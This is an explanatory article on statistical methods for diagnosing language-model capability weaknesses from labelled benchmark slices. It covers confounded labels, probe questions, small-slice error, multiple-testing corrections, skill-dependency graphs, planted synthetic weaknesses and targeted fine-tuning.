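The puzzle seems to require both capabilities, so a model with only one of them will usually fail. The failure lowers its score under both labels, including the one for the capability it has.

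Suppose half the prompts labeled "tracking a sequence of events" also require tracking objects, and a model has mastered only event tracking. If it solves 74% of the prompts that require only event tracking and 33% of the others, it will score about 54% under the label. A second model that has mastered both skills might score 74%. The evaluator would see a gap of about 20 points in event tracking, even though both models are equally good at it.

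These figures need some caution because models that have mastered two capabilities are usually stronger in general, and would probably beat the others on many prompts that require neither. Comparing only models with similar overall accuracy would help to rule out this explanation. On the word-count prompt, however, models with both capabilities did no better than models with the word-count capability alone, so general strength doesn't always produce the pattern found in the puzzle.

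A model can also score well under a label without having the capability, if many prompts in the slice don't require it. For example, models could answer the word-count prompt without the Urdu capability. That prompt is a counterexample to Moayeri and colleagues' argument that a model that lacks a capability will necessarily score low on its slice.

An evaluator with a Q-matrix can start by recomputing the score on only the prompts that have no other label. If the model's score on event tracking rises from 54% to 74% once prompts also labeled object tracking are removed, event tracking was not the problem. This works only if the Q-matrix is complete and enough prompts remain.

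### Asking about one step at a time

Moayeri and colleagues separated capabilities more directly, using the single-step questions mentioned at the start. For example, GPT-4o turns one step's conclusion, "The notes are B and E", into the question "What are the notes?"

The researchers chose 60 skills: the 20 with the lowest slice accuracy, 20 from the middle and the 20 with the highest. For each skill they wrote 20 of these probe questions and had each of the three models answer every question five times. GPT-4o then checked whether the five answers agreed. A model that contradicts itself must be wrong at least once, so the researchers could measure failure without knowing the right answers. This was useful because the original solutions contained mistakes.

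Models contradicted themselves more often on skills where their slice accuracy was lower (correlation −0.675). On a few skills, including identifying musical notes and counting objects, all three models contradicted themselves more than half the time. A low score on those slices is much better evidence of a real weakness, because the models also fail questions that require little besides the skill itself.

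The correlation still leaves more than half of the variation in inconsistency unexplained, and it would probably be weaker across all skills, because choosing the lowest, middle and highest slices exaggerates the spread. Some slices may therefore have low accuracy even though probing reveals no problem, and in those slices another capability is the likely cause. Since probing takes a lot of resources, Moayeri and colleagues suggest using slice accuracy to find suspicious skills and then probing only those, but they leave this for future work.

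Probes can miss errors that a model repeats, because a model that gives the same wrong answer five times looks consistent. To reduce this risk, GPT-4o also wrote pairs of yes-or-no questions about opposite claims, so that a model that always answers "yes" contradicts itself. Experts could also supply correct answers for a sample of the probes, which would reveal repeated mistakes.

Broad capabilities are harder to probe. Suppose model B from the opening example can identify when the posted acceptance took effect and when the withdrawal did, but can't determine whether there is a contract. It has passed both probes but failed to combine the answers, and combining them is what most people mean by deduction. Single-step questions would miss the weakness the evaluator was looking for.

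For those capabilities, an evaluator can write prompts that differ mainly in how much of the capability they require. In *Measurement Under Selection*, Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026) gave Claude Haiku 4.5 160 questions that each asked for a renewal code in a document full of linked tables. Some questions needed one lookup, from a project to its code, while others needed three, from the project to a vendor, then to a subsidiary, then to the code. Claude got 7.5% of the one-lookup questions wrong and 65% of the three-lookup questions. The subject matter was the same throughout, so it can't explain the gap.

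In several of the wrong answers, Claude gave the code for the vendor or the subsidiary, as if it had stopped partway through. Such an answer doesn't reveal the model's reasoning, as Repantis and colleagues point out, but it makes some explanations less likely, such as that Claude misunderstood the answer format.

### Small slices and many labels

Even if nothing else is wrong, a score on a small slice can be badly off by chance. If a model would get half of all prompts of a certain kind right, the 95% margin of error on 20 of them is

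1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5/20) ≈ 0.22.

A model whose true accuracy is 50% could easily score anywhere from 30% to 70% on a small group of prompts. With 100 prompts, the smallest slice that Moayeri and colleagues used, the margin is still about 10 points either way.

The problem gets worse when an evaluator checks many labels and reports the lowest scores. Suppose a model is equally good at 100 capabilities, and the evaluator tests each slice at the 5% level. This means that a slice with no real weakness has a 5% chance of looking weak. On average, five slices will look weak. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

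1 − 0.95^100 ≈ 99.4%.

When labels share prompts, their scores aren't independent, so false alarms tend to occur together. A few chance failures on the shared prompts might make "trigonometry", "geometry" and "spatial reasoning" all look weak, which could seem like a convincing pattern.

EvalTree accounts for how few prompts a branch has, but not for how many branches it tests. The user picks an accuracy threshold, and a binomial test gives the probability that a model whose true accuracy equals that threshold would score this low or lower. The branch counts as weak if that probability is below 5%. With a threshold of 40%, a branch with 20 prompts counts as weak only if the model solved three or fewer, which a model with a true accuracy of 40% would do 1.6% of the time. It would solve four or fewer 5.1% of the time, which just misses the limit. A branch with 100 prompts counts as weak if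 the model solved 31 or fewer.

EvalTree reports a branch only if all of its sub-branches with at least 20 prompts also pass the test. This keeps it from calling algebra a weakness when the model struggles only with abstract algebra, and probably also removes some false alarms. But each test uses the 5% level no matter how many branches there are. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that they don't correct for this and suggest that users allow for it when they choose the threshold. A lower threshold makes the results stricter, but the user still can't tell how many of the reported weaknesses are due to chance.

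One standard correction for running many tests, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 100 labels, each difference has to be significant at 0.05% instead of 5%. Arda and colleagues used it to compare 81 models with versions of the same models trained to follow instructions. On average, the estimated level rose by more than 0.01 on 38 of the 100 capabilities and fell by more than 0.01 on 36. After the correction, only 14 differences were significant. Eleven of those were improvements, mostly in following instructions.

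The Benjamini–Hochberg method is less strict. The evaluator ranks the labels from smallest *p*-value to largest and compares each *p*-value with a limit that rises down the list. With 100 labels, keeping false alarms to about 10% of the reported weaknesses means a limit of 0.001 for the smallest *p*-value, 0.002 for the second smallest, and so on. The evaluator then reports the last label whose *p*-value is within its limit, along with every label above it.

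Testing on new prompts is another check, because chance failures are unlikely to repeat. Repantis and colleagues split 115 questions from LongBench v2, a benchmark of questions about long documents, into two sets and looked for properties, such as question type, that went with more or fewer errors. On the first set, 20 of the 34 properties had a gap of at least 10 points in error rate. Only three of those 20 passed the check on the second set. The only gap distinguishable from chance on the first set shrank from 36 points to 5 on the second.

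Some published weaknesses seem to be examples of the same effect. Zeng and colleagues used TextDiff to find ten weaknesses of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on MATH, including "Understanding and applying properties of matrices and determinants". Llama answered 60% of the test prompts that a judging model matched to that label correctly, compared with 48.7% of the whole test set. EvalTree also reported a weakness in working with numeral systems, where Llama scored 46.5%, only slightly below its overall accuracy.

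EvalTree did better in a broader test, in which Zeng and colleagues placed new prompts on its tree and pooled those that landed on weak branches. The model's accuracy on the pooled prompts was generally below the threshold chosen for calling a branch weak, and it generally fell as that threshold was lowered. The weak branches as a group therefore contain real weaknesses, but an evaluator who wants to report one branch has to test it separately.

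These precautions make real weaknesses easier to miss. Repantis and colleagues simulated audits with 80 prompts in each half and one real gap among ten candidates. Their procedure confirmed a 15-point gap less than 9% of the time, and reached 80% only when the gap was about 36 points. They conclude that models could still have moderate weaknesses, even though they confirmed no pattern on the public benchmarks.

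By a rough calculation, a slice needs about 70 prompts to give an evaluator an 80% chance of detecting that a model's accuracy is 45% rather than 60%, if it is the only slice tested. With 100 labels and the Bonferroni correction, each slice needs about 180. More than a third of SkillEval's capabilities have fewer than ten prompts.

### Does one capability depend on another?

Scores under several labels can suggest how capabilities relate. In SkillEval, nearly all the models that had mastered dice-roll combinatorics had also mastered divisibility rules for factorials, but most of those that had mastered the divisibility rules hadn't mastered the combinatorics. Someone planning a model's training might conclude that the model should learn the divisibility rules first.

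The direction of the link doesn't support that. The two shares behind it, 52/55 and 52/167, have the same numerator, so the larger share always belongs to the rarer capability. As Arda and colleagues explain, every link therefore points from the more common capability to the rarer one, whether or not one helps with the other.

A link also required a strong association. The odds that a model had mastered the divisibility rules had to be more than ten times higher among models that had mastered the dice rolls than among models that hadn't, and they were several hundred times higher. But only 55 models had mastered the dice rolls, and those were probably among the best at mathematics generally. Such models would have mastered the divisibility rules even if dice rolls never involved them.

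To test whether chance could explain the links, Arda and colleagues shuffled which models had mastered each capability. Before they simplified the graph, the real data had 1,031 links, while none of the 200 shuffled versions had more than 51. Chance therefore can't explain most of the links, but general strength still could, because shuffling each capability separately also removes the tendency of strong models to be good at many things. Shuffling only among models with similar overall accuracy would be a better test.

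The individual links also vary with the cut-off for mastery and the family of models. Only 29 appeared at all three cut-offs. When Arda and colleagues built separate graphs for five families of models, including Llama and Qwen, any two families shared between 9% and 31% of their combined links. If one capability were necessary for another, the link should appear in most families with enough data to show it. Arda and colleagues don't claim that the links show prerequisites, and suggest that they reflect a mixture of difficulty and similar training data. They note that establishing a prerequisite would take an experiment, such as training models on one skill and measuring the effect on another.

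### Recovering planted weaknesses

Nobody has a complete list of a real model's weaknesses, so it is hard to tell how many a method has missed. Zeng and colleagues got around this by inventing a model. They wrote ten weaknesses for MATH, such as using Vieta's formulas, which relate a polynomial's coefficients to its roots. GPT-4o mini decided which prompts required each one. They then generated right and wrong answers at random, with the chance of a right answer set at

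0.7 × *d*^*m*,

where *m* is the number of planted weaknesses the prompt involves. With *d* = 0.2, the invented model solves 70% of ordinary prompts, 14% of those with one planted weakness, and under 3% of those with two.

Each method had to find the weaknesses from the answers alone. Precision is the average share of prompts under a reported weakness that involve a planted one. Recall is the average share of a planted weakness's prompts that fall under some reported one. F1 combines the two and is high only when both are high. These are the results with ten reported weaknesses and *d* = 0.2.

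| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EvalTree | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| TextDiff | 0.48 | 0.95 | 0.64 |
| QualEval | 0.35 | 1.00 | 0.52 |

QualEval found almost all the planted failures because its labels were so broad. "Employing logical reasoning and problem-solving strategies" covers so many MATH problems that it will include many of those failures, along with many prompts the model could solve. EvalTree was more specific and reported a weakness in "relationships among polynomial expressions and their roots using Vieta's formulas", which almost exactly matches one of the ten weaknesses Zeng and colleagues planted. It also reported "Solving and manipulating algebraic, quadratic, and probability equations", the loose branch name discussed earlier, which doesn't closely match any of the ten.

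This is good evidence that EvalTree can find a weakness when there is one. But a drop from 70% to 14% is easy to detect, and it was the largest of the three that Zeng and colleagues tried. With *d* = 0.5, the invented model would still solve 35% of the affected prompts. EvalTree kept its lead in most of the comparisons, including those with smaller drops.

The invented model is also simpler than a real one. It fails more often on certain prompts only because of the planted capabilities, so toxic requests, confusing formats and biased voters can't distort the results. The test shows that EvalTree can locate failures caused by weakness in a named capability, but not whether a real model's failures have that kind of cause.

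### Training on the labelled weaknesses

If a label identifies something a model can't do, practicing it should help. Zeng and colleagues tested this with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. EvalTree found nine weaknesses on MATH, and GPT-4o mini wrote 128 new practice problems with solutions, each based on one of the nine weaknesses chosen at random. For comparison, it wrote another 128 from a general description of mathematical reasoning.

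Training on the targeted problems raised Llama's accuracy on the test set from 48.7% to 52.4%. This gain was 2.5 times the gain from the general problems, which was therefore about 1.5 points. Problems based on weaknesses found by TextDiff and QualEval also helped less than those based on EvalTree's. On DS-1000, a set of Python programming problems, training on problems based on EvalTree's five weaknesses raised a different model's accuracy from 29.2% to 36.9%.

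So EvalTree's diagnosis was useful for choosing training data. Random groups of prompts with meaningless names would probably not have done as well. However, the advantage over general problems on MATH is modest, at about 22 of the 1,000 test prompts, and the published error bars reflect differences between five training runs, not the choice of test prompts.

It is less clear how much the labels contributed. For every new problem, GPT-4o mini received the name of a weakness and five example prompts from that branch, and the examples alone might have been enough to produce similar problems. To separate the two effects, someone could repeat the experiment with the examples but no label, and then with the examples and a label from another branch. If the results stayed the same, the grouping would explain them and the wording of the labels would hardly matter.

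*Skill-Aware Data Selection and Fine-Tuning for Data-Efficient Reasoning Distillation* (2026) offers some evidence that a label's wording can matter. Its training data included a chain of skill labels, from broad to specific. Broad labels alone helped little, specific labels helped more, and the full chain worked best. But a specific label also hints at how to solve the problem, which might help a model learn even if the label had nothing to do with the model's weaknesses.

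Difficulty could also explain part of EvalTree's result. Branches with low accuracy contain hard problems, and practice on hard problems may help more than practice on typical ones, whatever capability they involve. *CRAFT* (2026) looks for weaknesses in the separate criteria used to grade each answer. It compares its targeted training with training on problems based on randomly chosen prompts from the same field. This comparison controls for extra practice in the field, but the random prompts are probably easier on average. A stricter comparison would use equally hard prompts from outside the weak branches.

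Zeng and colleagues also report only the accuracy on the whole test set, so the improvement might not have come from the nine weaknesses. *Skill-Targeted Adaptive Training* (2025) builds a separate test for each of the ten skills that Llama 3.2 1B Instruct most often lacked. Targeted training improved those skills. Ordinary training data helped less, probably because its most common skills weren't the ones the model was missing.

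Even if training raises the score under the intended label, that doesn't prove the model lacked the capability beforehand. Training on 128 problems seems unlikely to teach a model much new mathematics. It may have taught the model to more reliably use methods it already knew, or to set out its work more carefully. In that case, "lacks the capability" would be too strong, and a better instruction might have produced some of the same gain without training.

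An evaluator could learn more by training two copies of the same model, one on deduction problems and the other on recall problems of similar difficulty and length. The evaluator would then test both copies on both kinds of problem, using subjects that were not in the training data. If each copy improved mainly at what it had practised, the evaluator could reasonably conclude that the labels name different capabilities and that the model had been weak in them. If both copies improved equally at both kinds, the training probably helped for some other reason, such as practice at writing out solutions.
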